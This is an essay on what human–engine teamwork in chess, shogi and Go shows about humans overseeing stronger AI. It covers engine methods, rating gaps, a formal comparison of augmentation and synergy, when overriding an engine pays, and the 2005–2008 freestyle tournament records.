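# What board games after superhuman engines reveal about human oversight and complementarity

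## How engines overtook human players, and what was left for people to do

An engine is a computer program that chooses or evaluates moves in a board game. The best engines have played chess better than any person for about twenty years, and Go and shogi (Japanese chess) for about ten. People kept playing all three games, and many began using engines as tools. From 1998, organisers held chess events where players could consult an engine during the game, and some later events were open to any mixture of people and machines. Other players secretly consulted engines in games where the rules forbade it.

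This history bears on whether a person can add anything to a program that plays better than they do, and for how long. People who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves face the same question. The history also bears on how well officials can detect hidden engine help and how often they accuse honest players, which are concerns for teachers, editors and employers who suspect undisclosed AI help.

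### How an engine chooses a move

A traditional engine combines search with evaluation. The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. The evaluation gives a score to each position where a branch ends. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming each side chooses its best move, until every move available now has a value.

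*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers maintain, worked in 2016. Its programmers specified features of a position, such as the material on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the kings, and weighted them partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The program added up the weighted features to evaluate the position. Such a sum means little halfway through an exchange of captures, so the program first played the captures out. Alpha-beta pruning saved much of the work by dropping a move once the search had found one reply that made the move worse than an alternative, without examining the other replies.

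The same paper introduced AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It replaced the handwritten evaluation with a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Given a position, the network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search used both to decide which lines to follow. DeepMind trained the network on games the program played against itself, adjusting the numbers to bring the estimates closer to the actual results and the probabilities closer to the moves the search had favoured. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. In a hundred games against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew 72. The match showed that a learned evaluation could make up for a far smaller search, although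 it was not a clean comparison of methods because the two programs ran on very different hardware.

Engine programmers soon combined the two approaches. In August 2020 the Stockfish project added a small neural network to evaluate positions and kept its alpha-beta search. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates version 12, released that September, 168 points above version 11 at the shortest time limit and 90 points above it at the longest.

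### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's engineers then rewrote the evaluation function, improved the endgame databases and hired more grandmasters as advisers. In the rematch of May 1997, the machine, which evaluated 200 million positions a second, won 3.5–2.5. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that a program is the stronger player. Better evidence came over the next two decades, as chess programs with designs very like Deep Blue's
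 improved steadily, as Silver and colleagues noted.

Shogi took longer because the board is larger and players can return captured pieces to play as their own, which makes the search much harder. A program beat Kunio Yonenaga, a retired professional, in 2012. In March 2013 the program Ponanza beat Shinichi Sato, the first active professional to lose to a computer, according to The Japan Times in *Computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (2013). As late as 2017, Silver and colleagues wrote that the strongest shogi programs had "only recently" defeated human champions.

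In Go the change was abrupt. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, says in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win came a decade before many experts had thought it possible. Lee announced his retirement in November 2019, according to ITPro. In May 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play without human games, followed the same year.

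Stockfish is the strongest chess engine of 2026. It won the spring final of the Top Chess Engine Championship 59–41, its twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Testers were running version 19 by early September, and by the project's own measurements it gained up to 44 rating points on version 18. The project trained the new version's network on hundreds of billions of positions, using scores from a network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers built on AlphaZero's ideas.

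### How large the gap is

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, after the statistician Arpad Elo. If the opponent's rating is higher by some gap, a player should on average score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, derives the formula from betting odds. The odds between two players depend only on the difference in their ratings, and every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. At a gap of 400 the weaker side's odds are 1 to 10, which gives an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09. At a gap of 800 the odds are 1 to 100 and the expected score is 1/101, or about 0.01. That is one point in a hundred games, which could be two draws and ninety-eight losses.

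Rating gaps of 400 and 800 points both occur in practice. When Stockfish 14 came out in 2021, the Stockfish project put it at least 400 points ahead of version 7, a top engine of 2016. Version 7 would thus have scored about nine per cent against it. The gap of 800 is roughly the distance between the best engines and the best people, if both are placed on a single scale, as the Buffalo notes do. Only thirteen people have ever held a rating of 2800 or more, while engines reach past 3600.

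Engine and human ratings probably do not belong on a single scale. A player's rating changes only through results, rising or falling after each event in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected score. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about a game between engines. Engines play almost all their rated games against other engines, and people play theirs against people, so few results link the two sets of ratings. The chess site Lichess tells its users that ratings compare players only within the same pool. Pohl (2026), who tests engines on his own machines for the *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, labels his figures "Celo", for computer Elo, because he says engine chess has no realistic human numbers.

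The rating lists support his point. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, each for a different variant with shuffled starting positions. The Computer Chess Index rates the same version between 3553 and 3665, depending on the time limit. Larry Kaufman writes in the forum thread *A direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* that rating differences are larger in tests between computers than they would be on the human scale. The human scale has also needed correction. In March 2024 the international federation, FIDE, raised the ratings of players between 1000 and 2000 by up to 400 points, because ratings in that range had become poor predictors of results.

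Handicap games measure the gap more directly because the person plays against the engine. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, lost a series of blitz games 14–2 to a version of Leela that started each game without a knight (*Man and machine*, The Spectator Australia, 2025). He also lost 9.5–4.5 when the engine started without a rook, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

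Blitz allows only a few minutes for a whole game, which favours the machine. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), from the Leela Chess Zero project, describes a slower test with prize money and safeguards against cheating. The human players, rated from 1900 to 2463, had ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to a dozen games at once. Starting a rook down, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. In each loss, its opponent played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, by Lichess's measure.

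The Leela project estimates that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would be an even match for its engine at slow chess with an extra knight. That estimate comes from the engine's own developers and rests on few slow games, since the Jerusalem event included only two at knight odds. The bot performed about 600 points better in rook-odds blitz against elite grandmasters than it did in the slower Jerusalem games. A person's chance against an engine depends heavily on the time available, and presumably so does their chance of catching its mistakes.

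### What a person can do beside an engine

People who are allowed to consult an engine can do several jobs, which call for different skills. Before the game, people choose the program and its hardware, adjust its settings and prepare the openings. According to Wilkenfeld's 2019 essay *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, the first fifteen moves or more of a game between top grandmasters may be prepared in advance. Wilkenfeld writes that elite players keep engines running around the clock, direct them towards particular positions and compare their evaluations, so that professional chess has become in large part "an exercise in IT management".

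During play, the person can suggest a move for the engine to examine, perhaps one its search has set aside. When two engines disagree, the person can choose between them. The person can also override the engine and play a different move from the one it recommends. Overriding is the hardest of the three for a weak player, who has to recognise an error by the stronger engine.

People also set the engine's goal. A player who needs a win in the last round should avoid a line that leads safely to a draw, but an engine can't take the tournament standings into account unless somebody builds them into its settings. A similar problem arose in Jerusalem. Leela's developers had set it up for opponents strong enough to score half the points at the given odds, so it often allowed an early draw by repetition when the opening went well for the human. Weaker players took the draw, though someone who knew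 the opponent could have set the engine to play on.

In 2019 Wilkenfeld could still write that teams of a human and a computer were better than any computer playing alone. This view was common, and many people took these teams, which players call "centaurs", as a model for work with AI in general. The claim requires synergy, meaning that the team plays better than the engine alone. Augmentation requires only that the person plays better with the engine than without it, and a weak player can play far better just by copying the engine's moves.

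The same distinction matters for oversight, which consists of authority over a system's decisions and the ability to notice and correct its errors. Tournament rules can provide the authority by giving the human the final choice of move, but they can't provide the ability. Wilkenfeld describes amateurs who follow a grandmaster game with an engine on the screen and "know" the best move before the players do, yet couldn't explain the logic behind it. If one of them had the right to override the engine, the decision would formally be theirs, but they would be no more likely to catch a mistake. Strong players can also lose some of this ability. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Wilkenfeld that if you are used to looking at computer lines, "your brain will not switch on" during a game.

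### Why games are a useful test

In most occupations it is hard to say whether a person improved on a machine's advice, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. This is easier to judge in board games, because each game ends in a result that both sides accept and leaves a complete record of the moves. Organisers can test an engine alone and a human-engine team under the same conditions and compare their scores. An engine can also evaluate every move in the record. Regan (2023), in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, models human play from these evaluations, using no chess information except how much worse each move was than the engine's best.

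Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, agree that chess measures the quality of decisions with unusual precision, but caution that it measures how good a move was, not how the player arrived at it. Researchers have used this precision less than one might expect. Of the 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 that the paper classified, seven evaluated whether people and machines complement each other.

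An engine is also unreliable for evaluating a person's decision to override it, because it will tend to rate the override as a mistake whether or not it was one. A fair assessment requires a stronger program, a much longer search or the results of many games.

Game results also have a weakness as evidence at the top level, because most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. Silver and colleagues noted that frequent draws compress the rating scale among strong players. Pohl starts his test games from openings that favor White so that some will be decisive, but almost half of his 120,000 games were still drawn, and White won nearly all the rest. When both sides play almost perfectly, a human could improve one side's play without changing the score.

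The larger limits on what chess can show about human oversight come from the nature of games. The rules of chess do not change during play, both players see the whole board, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A person and an engine on a team therefore play for the same result, and the person learns within hours or days whether they got it. People in a hospital or government department that takes advice from an AI system may first have to argue about the goal, and they may never find out whether the advice was good.

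## When a weaker human can improve a stronger engine

### Two measures of what a person adds

Ciancarini and Pareschi write P(H) for the performance of a human alone, P(A) for that of the engine alone and P(H+A) for the two together. Performance can be any outcome that makes sense for all three, such as points scored against the same opponents. They then define

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

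where max means the larger of the two numbers. Suppose a player scores 10 points in 100 games against a field of strong programs. An engine scores 70 against the same field, and the player scores 65 when using that engine. Augmentation is +55 and synergy is −5. The player has improved enormously, but the engine would have scored more without them.

A claim of synergy therefore requires results for the human alone, the engine alone and the team. A study that compares players with and without an engine can establish only augmentation, however large the improvement. Some outcomes, such as how much a program helps people learn chess, can be measured in people but have no engine-alone result for comparison.

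Few chess studies could pass this test. Ciancarini and Pareschi counted seven groups of studies as evaluating complementarity, but even that may be too many, because their category does not separate synergy from augmentation. None of the 28 groups on language models was among the seven. The distinction matters in practice because a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Ciancarini and Pareschi cite, found augmentation but no synergy on average across human-AI experiments.

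Synergy is also known only after the fact, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. A player at the board can't use it to decide whether to trust their own objection to the engine's move.

### When an override pays

Suppose the engine errs in a share e of positions. The person corrects a share c of those errors, which means noticing the error and also finding the right move. They spoil a share s of the engine's good moves by playing something worse. If an average correction is worth G and an average spoiled move costs L, overriding pays when

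e × c × G > (1 − e) × s × L

Suppose a person objects to 30% of an engine's errors, always supplying the right move when they do, but also objects to 5% of its correct moves. Suppose also that the stakes are equal, so G = L. The table shows the results for three engines over 1,000 positions.

| Engine's errors | Errors corrected | Good moves spoiled | Good moves, engine alone | Good moves, with overrides |
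|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 820 |
| 143 | 43 | 43 | 857 | 857 |
| 20 | 6 | 49 | 980 | 937 |

The person is equally skilled in every row. They improve an engine that errs in one position in five, make no net difference to one that errs in about one in seven, and weaken one that errs in one in fifty.

Even a person who caught all 20 errors made by the best of these engines would lose more by spoiling 49 good moves than they gained. To help while still catching 30% of the errors, they would have to object to no more than about six of the 980 good moves. Six corrections could also outweigh 49 spoiled moves if each correction gained more than about eight times what a spoiled move lost. That is conceivable for someone who stops the engine from throwing away a won game and otherwise only replaces good moves with slightly worse ones.

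*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this condition for yes-or-no decisions with equal stakes. It assumes that the AI is more accurate than the human and that the team gives any answer the two agree on. Synergy then exists exactly when more than half of the overrides replace a wrong answer. In the example, 60 of 100 overrides of the weakest engine do so, compared with 6 of 55 overrides of the strongest. Chess is harder than yes-or-no decisions in one respect, because a player who rejects a bad move still has to find a good one among dozens, while rejecting a wrong yes leaves only the right answer.

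Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In the three studies where the team achieved synergy, the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and every team did worse than the AI alone. Radiologists reading knee scans, for example, correctly overruled the AI 202 times but wrongly overruled it 238 times. They scored 76% alone and 77% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 80%.

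The authors call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts fit better with the explanation that these clinicians overrode the AI too often, like the person in the example. The radiologists kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. The other three failures show the same pattern less strongly.

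In the example with 200 engine errors, someone with perfect judgement would accept the person's 60 good objections, refuse the 40 bad ones, and reach 860 good moves. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses this kind of perfect case-by-case choice as a stricter baseline for synergy. A team that only chooses between the human's answer and the machine's cannot beat this baseline, so it is better understood as the most that overriding can achieve than as a target.

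### Where a weaker player could know better

A player who is much weaker than an engine overall may still be able to override it usefully. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, studied combinations whose error rate on each kind of case lies between the human's and the algorithm's. Such a combination can't achieve synergy if one partner does at least as well as the other on every kind of case, or if each partner's error rate is the same on all kinds. The player therefore needs to handle some type of position better than the engine does. A gap of 800 rating points doesn't rule this out, because ratings reflect average performance over whole games. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, found considerable room for synergy in simulated chess teams, at least in principle.

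The player must also recognise such a position when it arises, and comparing their own confidence with the engine's is a poor way to do so. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) examined fixed rules that turn two partners' probabilities into a single yes-or-no decision. They assumed that the probabilities were calibrated, meaning that events a partner gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Unless such a rule practically always follows the same partner, it does worse than the weaker partner in some situations. A rule avoids this only if one partner's role is limited to correcting the other's obvious errors.

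Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found both difficulties in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, and the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. Combining human and AI judgments raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

Working with the machine may also shrink the advantage. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors resembled the model's more closely when they had its help. A chess player who reads the engine's main line before looking at the position could easily miss what the engine misses.

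### A boundary that moves

Ciancarini and Pareschi use the term "dynamic complementarity boundary" for the line between decisions where human and engine together beat either alone and decisions where the stronger partner does at least as well without help. The line shifts with the partners' relative strength, how they divide the work and who has the final say. As the engine improves, the person has fewer errors to correct but just as many chances to do damage. They call a person in this position an "asymmetric error channel". In the worked example, the boundary for choosing moves is an engine error rate of one in seven positions.

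Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) find a similar boundary in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, without assuming a fixed habit of objecting. In their model, a person and an AI hold evidence that partly overlaps. The person treats the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence, so they count the shared pieces twice. Suppose the person already has 45% of the AI's evidence, and their own evidence is as precise as what everyone knew at the start. By the paper's formulas, the assisted person does better than either the person or the AI alone until the AI's evidence is about 1.5 times as precise as the person's, after which the AI does better alone. With an overlap of 67%, the assisted person does best only while the AI's evidence is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise as theirs, and above 75% there is no such range.

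In the same model, a person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, however strong it became, and would do better only if they had knowledge the AI lacked. A doctor who has examined the patient may well have such knowledge. A chess player and an engine work from the same board, so any extra knowledge the player has must come from understanding the position differently.

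The idea of a moving boundary is hard to refute as it stands, because it fits whether a team beats its engine or fails to. Researchers could test it by changing only the engine and keeping the players and their way of working the same. If the idea is right, players should gain less from overriding the engine as it gets stronger. If their gain held steady or grew over several generations of engines, the prediction would be wrong. That could happen if the remaining errors were ones people recognise at a glance, so that c rises while e falls. Players given an old or deliberately slowed engine should also achieve synergy again. If they don't, stronger engines did not cause its loss.

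Ciancarini and Pareschi also argue that as engines improve, a person's value may shift to choosing and tuning the tools, setting goals and handling exceptions. They rely partly on tournament data from Krakowski and colleagues, in which ordinary chess ability predicted results less well once strong engines took part. To test the claim, researchers could give several people the same programs, hardware and time and let them choose the settings. They could then compare the results with those from the default settings and from a simple automatic rule, such as always using the top-rated engine. If the people did no better than the rule over many games, they would no longer be adding value, at least in that job.

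Before running such a test, researchers must decide what "the engine alone" means. Someone who picks the best of three engines beats their average but only equals the best one, so whether that choice counts as synergy depends on which baseline is used for P(A).

Goals are harder still to assess, because P(A) and P(H+A) are comparable only if everyone agrees on what to measure. Researchers could use last-round games that a player must win to compare a person who adjusts how much risk the engine takes with a program that makes the same adjustment from the standings. If the program won the prize as often, a person would not be needed even for this choice.

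### How draws hide differences in skill

All these tests depend on game results, and sound play in chess usually ends in a draw. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had AlphaZero play itself under the normal rules and nine variants. It played 10,000 games of each at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute. More thinking time led to more draws under every set of rules. In normal chess, White's average score fell from 51.8% to 50.8%, closer to the 50% that perfect play would give if the game is a theoretical draw.

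If a position is a draw both before and after a correction, and the opponent makes no mistake, the correction gains no points, so G is zero in the override condition.

Even a correction that wins games can take many games to detect. If a team plays its own engine and wins 3% of the games, loses 1% and draws the rest, it scores only 51%, a lead of about seven rating points. Chance alone would make the score of a ten-game match vary by far more than that. The team would need about 400 games for its lead to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

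A draw rate of 96% is plausible. In the forum thread *Mystery engine at CCC* (2023), Larry Kaufman counted about that share of draws for one top engine against seven close rivals, on a rating list that uses fairly balanced openings. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) expect close to 90% when evenly matched engines start from unbiased positions with plenty of time. They warn that a 100-game final with 95 draws might be decided by three wins to two, which could be pure luck. If two engines were equal, 62.5% of matches with five decisive games would end 3–2.

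Their remedy, like Pohl's, is to use openings that favour one side, with each engine playing both sides. In the final of the championship's twentieth season, for example, the organisers arranged the openings from least to most biased. Sadler reports in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish and Leela had five wins each after 70 games, and that Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 and lost three. Stockfish may have been the better engine all along, or it may have been better only in lopsided positions. More games from balanced openings might not have tested either possibility.

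But an opening can also be so biased that the favoured side wins whoever is playing it. The Stockfish project's discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* reports a match between two copies of the engine, one with twice the search. The tester judged that about a quarter of the 500 openings were so biased that even this advantage could not decide the pair of games played from each.

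### Computing power as a substitute for the person

The same match shows roughly how much extra computing power helps. The copy that could examine 200,000 positions a move won 416 games, lost 122 and drew 462 against the copy with 100,000, a score of 64.7%, or about 105 rating points. A person can get this kind of gain by waiting twice as long. However, the unbalanced openings and very short searches make the figure larger than it would be in serious play, and each further doubling brings less.

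A human-engine team often has more computing power than the engine it is compared with. It may run several programs on several machines, and its engines keep searching while the person thinks. If the team takes ten minutes over a move and the engine alone gets two, part of the apparent synergy comes from the extra eight minutes of search. A fair comparison gives the engine the same hardware and the full ten minutes.

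The person's time matters too. Ferrario and colleagues object that the usual yes-or-no measure of synergy ignores the size of the gain and the resources it took. A player who spends an evening steering the engine towards one good move has made a real contribution, but if the engine would have found the move after another minute, a faster computer would have been a more efficient way to find it.

Researchers can check this by returning to the positions where an override succeeded and letting the engine search two, four or ten times as long. If the engine then finds the person's move, the person saved it computing time. If it still chooses its original move, the person knew something that the longer search did not find.

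## Tournament records of human-engine teams, 1998 to 2017

From 2005 to 2008, human-engine teams and unaided engines competed in the same chess tournaments for substantial prizes, so the results are relevant to synergy. However, organisers did not design chess tournaments to compare a team with its own engine on equal hardware. Entrants brought whatever machines, programs and preparation they had, and often kept them secret.

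### Kasparov against Topalov

The year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov launched advanced chess, in which each player consults an engine at the board. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria in León, Spain, and they drew the six-game match 3–3. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Kasparov attributed the closer result to the machines, which he said had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

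The scores fit this explanation, but ten games is a small sample. Because both players had an engine, the match could show how engine help changed the gap between them, but not whether either played better than the engine would have alone. León hosted similar events for leading players until 2002.

### The freestyle events of 2005 to 2008

Freestyle chess tournaments were open to both human-engine teams and unaided engines. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of them, known as the PAL/CSS events, on a server run by the German company ChessBase. Players could use any help they liked. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in many of the events and reported on them, notes that advanced chess, by contrast, restricted computer use and excluded help from other people. Most PAL/CSS events had a qualifying stage and a final, with an hour for each player plus 15 seconds a move.

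Entrants played under nicknames and did not have to reveal who or what chose their moves, so the table depends partly on what they disclosed afterwards.

| Event | Winner | People in the winning team | Unaided engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. June 2005 | ZackS | Two amateurs | One of eight quarter-finalists, which lost |
| 2. April 2006 | Zor_Champ | Unclear | Four of eight finalists |
| 3. July 2006 | Rajlich | An engine programmer, a grandmaster and an international master | None of eight finalists |
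| 4. October 2006 | Xakru | Two strong correspondence players | Two of ten finalists, sharing third place |
| 5. March 2007 | Flying Saucers | One player rated 2163 | One finalist came ninth of ten |
| 6. June 2007 | Rajlich | The same programmer and international master | Five of ten qualifiers; the best-known came sixth |

Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer that the sponsor was developing, did badly in the first event, which many had expected it to win. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), a 16-processor version playing without human help came 24th of 43 in the main stage. A 32-processor version with some human intervention came 16th, though its developers had installed it only two days earlier and had not fully tested it. The only unaided engine to reach the quarter-finals lost there to a grandmaster using a computer.

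Six of the eight quarter-finalists included titled players, and ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess-playing entity on the planet. However, the organisers had admitted titled players directly to the main stage, and only eleven of its 43 entrants had come through the qualifier. Titled players could have filled most of the quarter-final places simply because there were so many of them. A week later, a team with no titled players won the tournament.

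An unaided engine may have won the second event. The winner, Zor_Champ, ran on Hydra, and in the first event that nickname had belonged to the version of Hydra that played without human help. In *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel reported only rumours that Zor_Champ's operator combined Hydra with other engines and chose between their moves. In 2007 he still wrote as if no unaided engine had become champion, so he presumably believed that a person had been involved.

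The organisers then gave players more time so that the human component would have "more opportunity for analysis" (ChessBase, *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*, 2006). About 30 of the roughly 100 entries in the third event were unattended engines, and none reached the final, according to Nickel's *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion* (2006). If every entry had been equally likely to qualify, the chance that no unattended engine would reach the final was about one in twenty. Three of these engines reached the tie-breaks, however, and Nickel thought a different outcome had been equally possible.

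The engines then gained ground in the qualifying stages. Dagh Nielsen, a finalist in the fourth event, estimated that they made up 30–50% of the field. They took two of the ten places in the final and finished a point behind the winners. One of them lost its last game, and a win would have tied it for first, as Nickel noted in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (2006). In the sixth event, half the qualifiers and about half the field ran unattended. Mission Control, a 32-processor machine running the engine Rybka, came first among them, as Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

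Mission Control came only sixth in the final. Unaided engines had also won the qualifying stages of the second and fourth events without winning the title. Nickel attributed this to the engines' difficulty against well-prepared opponents, who knew the pairings of a final in advance. But a player who finishes first out of a hundred over eight rounds has probably been lucky as well as strong, and tends to do worse next time.

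Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) gives results for the sixth final that allow a rough direct comparison of teams with unaided engines. Six finalists played as teams. The other four had qualified as unaided engines, and the comparison assumes they also played the final unaided. They scored 8.5 points in 24 games against the teams. One team, Klosterfrau, let its engine play alone in all but two of its games. Excluding the three games in which Klosterfrau's engine played alone against another engine, the teams won seven, drew thirteen and lost one. Their score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points and is more than two standard errors above an even result.

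The teams' advantage did not obviously come from faster machines, since Mission Control had 32 processors and several of the teams used four-processor computers. Their opening preparation may explain part of it. Klosterfrau tied for second place although a person took part in only two of its nine games, and Nickel attributed this partly to Klosterfrau's strong book of prepared openings. A person had contributed to that book before the game, but any engine could have used it.

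Anson Williams captained Ibermax, which won the seventh event in September 2007, according to ChessBase's *Chess Festival in Benidorm*. In the qualifying stage of the eighth event, in April 2008, 55% of games were draws, up from about 50% in earlier events at the same speed. ChessBase also reported that the share of games shorter than 31 moves, most of them draws, had doubled to 20%.

### Two amateurs and Kasparov's claim about process

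ZackS, the team that won the first event, consisted of Steven Cramton, a sports coach with a US rating of 1685, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator rated about 1400. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5–1.5. Spectators suspected that Kasparov was helping them. He denied it and added that under freestyle rules "only the moves they played count", according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). ZackS had also won both earlier stages by a full point, with 6 out of 7 and 6.5 out of 8, so the result did not depend on one lucky match.

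The two players described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and mainly two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They usually began with three or fewer candidate moves, which came from their own experience or from agreement between the engines. Each player investigated different lines. When one found a promising continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They said they knew how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position and could see past its horizon, the depth at which its search stops.

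Generalizing from their win, Kasparov argued in 2010 that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and an inferior process.

The team's own report supports this only in part. Cramton and Stephen worked methodically, and stronger players with computers finished behind them. But Cramton and Stephen also knew a lot about chess openings, which their ratings don't reflect. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server. In the decisive game against Dobrov, he used an opening he had tested in hundreds of them, including a pawn advance on move 16 he had found in a recent correspondence game. At that point the team had more time on its clock than at the start, and Dobrov was already in difficulty. On move 23, the team rejected the move nearly all its engines preferred and played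 a queen move to make Dobrov misplace his own queen. They won, but the engines' choice might also have won.

Kasparov's comparison with "a strong computer alone" is better supported, because the unaided Hydra scored three points fewer than ZackS over eight rounds. But a machine from the same family won the next event, with or without human help.

ZackS had mixed results in later events. If it owed its success to a better process, it should have continued to do well, at least until others copied that process. In the second event Stephen let Shredder play alone, at least in the last round, and missed the final. He shared third place in the fourth event under another name, and ChessBase lists ZackS among the finalists of the fifth. In the sixth it came 54th of 112. By then it ranked 33rd in the freestyle ratings, with 2616 after 65 games. The Rajlich team, which included titled players and Vasik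 Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, was rated 2740 after 62 games. By the Elo formula, it would score about 67% against ZackS.

Rivals may have caught up by adopting similar methods, in which case Kasparov could still be right. But nobody measured the quality of any team's process except by its results. The grandmasters who lost in 2005 may have had an inferior process, weaker opening preparation or slower computers. A proper test would give players of different strengths the same machines and openings and assign them methods at random.

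### How people helped their engines, and how they hurt them

The games show some ways a weaker player could improve a stronger engine's play. One was to play a line forward on an analysis board, so that the engine's search started several moves deeper, and then return to the actual position with the results. In the first round of the sixth final, the Flyingfatman team led Mission Control into a sharp opening and played a move outside its opponent's prepared book. Mission Control's engine kept playing quickly when it needed to search for longer. After a short analysis of this kind, the Flyingfatman team found a bishop move that set up a queen sacrifice six moves later. Mission Control could not yet detect the sacrifice, and it resigned two moves later.

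In another example, late in a qualifying game at the fourth event, Rybka, playing White, gave up a pawn to keep the enemy king out. Black could have given the pawn back and broken through with a simple manoeuvre, but neither Rybka nor the spectators' engines found it. A person can recognise this kind of error more easily than an engine can. Zor_Champ, playing Black with only two minutes left, shuffled its pieces for more than ten moves before it found the winning idea.

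Nielsen, a Danish mathematician who played alone as Flying Saucers, did much of his work before the fifth event began. While studying a popular opening, he found an idea in which Black gives up a rook for a bishop to trap White's king and queen in passive positions. No engine of the time would have chosen the sacrifice. When he played it in the first round of the final, his opponents at first wondered whether his mouse had slipped. They spent twenty minutes on one of their next moves while he still had a full hour, and he won. He came up with the idea himself, but he also had months to analyse it with an engine, while his opponents had minutes to do so with theirs.

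Nielsen, who had come second in the fourth event, said he used two copies of Rybka there. One ran on a fast computer that Rajlich had lent him and searched for the best line. The other ran on his own slower machine and displayed the best two to four moves, so he could see how many alternatives were worth checking. He said he would have had little chance in the final without the extra hardware.

People also lost points that their engines would have kept. An engine playing alone could crash or lose its connection, but a human partner could also make mouse slips and use up time on the clock. In the third final, a mouse slip on move 17 by the Dutch player behind Campolungo turned an equal position into a lost one. He made another three rounds later, as Nickel reported in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (2006). Nickel's own two-man team lost its tie-break because, he thought,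 the partners had not divided the work strictly enough. Joerg Blauert, an international master who probably intervened more than anyone else in the fourth final, repeatedly ran short of time. The following year he ran out of time in a drawish position.

Software can do some of what the teams did. Shredder's interface has offered a mode called Triple Brain, in which a program chooses between the moves that two engines propose. A person who compares two engines therefore contributes only if they choose better than such a program would.

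### Whether the teams played better moves

Results from a few finals depend heavily on luck and preparation, so Regan examined the moves as well. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each, including 850 from the PAL/CSS events. Regan had Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, analyse the positions to a fixed depth. He measured how often each player's moves matched the engine's first choice and how much worse than that choice the played moves were on average.

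*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the 850 freestyle performances with 849 by unaided engines from the same period, 2005 to 2008. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have filled about half of the top 100 places. Freestyle entries took 85 of those places when performances were ranked by move matching, but slightly fewer than half when they were ranked by average error.

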